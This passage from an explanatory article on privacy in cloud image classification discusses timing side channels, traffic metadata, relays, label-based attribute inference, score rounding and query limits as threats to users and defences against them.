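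Inferring the exits from real response times on a graphics card gave almost the same result. In protected hardware, response times differed more between exits, which made the exits easier to identify. Across ten target properties on four image collections, the attack was right 79% of the time on average and found 71% of the targeted pictures. It did worst on microscope images of breast tissue.

An outsider can exploit timing too. *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) considers an attacker who is another customer of the same service and can watch a victim's encrypted traffic. The attacker sends their own labelled pictures, records the response times and trains a small network to guess an attribute from those times. This raised the chance of a correct guess by a factor of up to 9.89. For example, a network that checked photos of skin moles tended to answer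 faster when the mole was harmless. Not every such network leaks this much, but *FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) considers attackers who can create timing leaks by influencing the training.

The remedy is to make the response time independent of the picture. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) states that running times should ideally be statistically similar for any two inputs. A multi-exit service could hold every answer back until the slowest possible picture would have finished, but users would then lose the speed of the early exits. PrivEdge and fully homomorphic encryption largely avoid the problem, because the servers have no access to the network's confidence scores and so do the same work for every picture.

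### Accounts, addresses and relays

Encryption hides what a message contains but not that someone sent it. Akinsanya and Brennan list packet sizes, timing and direction among the details that remain visible in encrypted traffic. The provider also knows which account sent the message, and the internet address often gives a rough location.

If the phone crops out each face and sends it as a separate request, the provider can count the requests to learn how many people are in the photo. The phone could hide this by always sending, say, four crops and using black squares for the spare ones, but the servers would then do up to four times the work.

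The provider can also learn from repeated queries. *CPAR* (Tian, Hou and Yuan, 2018), a system that lets a cloud service suggest keywords for encrypted photos, is designed to stop the server from telling whether several requests come from the same image. Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption help because they use fresh random numbers each time, so the same photo looks different on every upload. But if the user releases exact scores, the provider can match those instead, since a fixed classifier gives the same photo the same scores.

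A *relay* run by another company hides the user's address from the service. The phone encrypts the request so that only the service can open it, then sends it through the relay. The relay sees the phone's address but can't read the request, and the service sees only the relay's address. Apple uses a relay for its encrypted landmark search, and Meta uses one for its AI glasses. Like PrivEdge's two servers, this works only if the two companies don't pool their records. They could also match requests by time and size, unless many users send requests of equal size at about the same moment.

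A relay can't hide the user if the request includes an account name, and a social network needs the account to publish a photo. The service could split the upload into two steps. The phone would first have the photo checked anonymously through the relay. If the photo passed, the phone would receive a signed certificate for it and submit both under the sister's account. The provider would see that someone had tried to post a picture of the brother, but not who. The sister could still give herself away, for example by posting three other photos from the same party a minute later. PrivEdge doesn't include anything like this two-step upload.

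### Labels, rounding, private results and query limits

Releasing only the label defeats the entropy method, because the label is the same whether the network's confidence is high or low. To hide an attribute in a yes-or-no label, the provider would have to make the classifier give wrong answers about smiles, which users could notice. Malekzadeh and colleagues compared raw scores with probabilities but didn't test labels alone.

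Even a label that carries only its intended information reveals something about correlated attributes. Smiling and an open mouth are both present or both absent in about 78% of the CelebA training pictures. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an attack that infers a sensitive attribute from labels alone. Such attacks typically assume that the attacker already knows other facts about the person. The paper's proposed defence makes the classifier's answer provably stable under small changes to the input, so that a wider range of values for the sensitive attribute fits the same answer. A label with 501 possible values, like the filter's verdict, can itself be the sensitive fact.

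**Rounding the scores** does much less. It works against a client who tries to rebuild training faces, because that attack relies on tiny changes in confidence. But a provider that designs its own scores can space them widely enough to survive rounding. The mixed scores of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 are unchanged by rounding to one decimal place, and 0.95 and 0.75 remain distinct. A score from 0 to 1 with one decimal place has 11 possible values, enough to encode three yes-or-no answers, which need eight. Releasing probabilities instead of raw scores helps a little, because different raw scores, such as (2, 1) and (5, 4), can give the same probabilities. Adding noise to the scores would hide more but also make honest services less accurate.

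If **only the user can open the result**, the provider gains nothing by hiding information in it. In CPAR, the cloud returns encrypted keywords, which the phone decrypts and ranks. The server still learns which of two encrypted images is closer to the query, because it needs this to guide its search. This approach suits a private photo album but not an age check or a filter, where the service has to act on the answer. In those cases, the phone could open the scores and pass on only the label, if the service can check that the phone reports it truthfully.

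**Query limits** mainly restrain users and outsiders, because the provider can test its own model as often as it likes, and the attacks on scores and response times need only one query from each victim. Akinsanya and Brennan assume that their attacker can send unlimited queries without anyone noticing, and a limit would make it harder to collect enough response times. In a photo filter, a limit would also slow someone who keeps editing a blocked photo until it passes. It would not stop a user from finding out whether a particular person has registered, since uploading one good photo of them is often enough.
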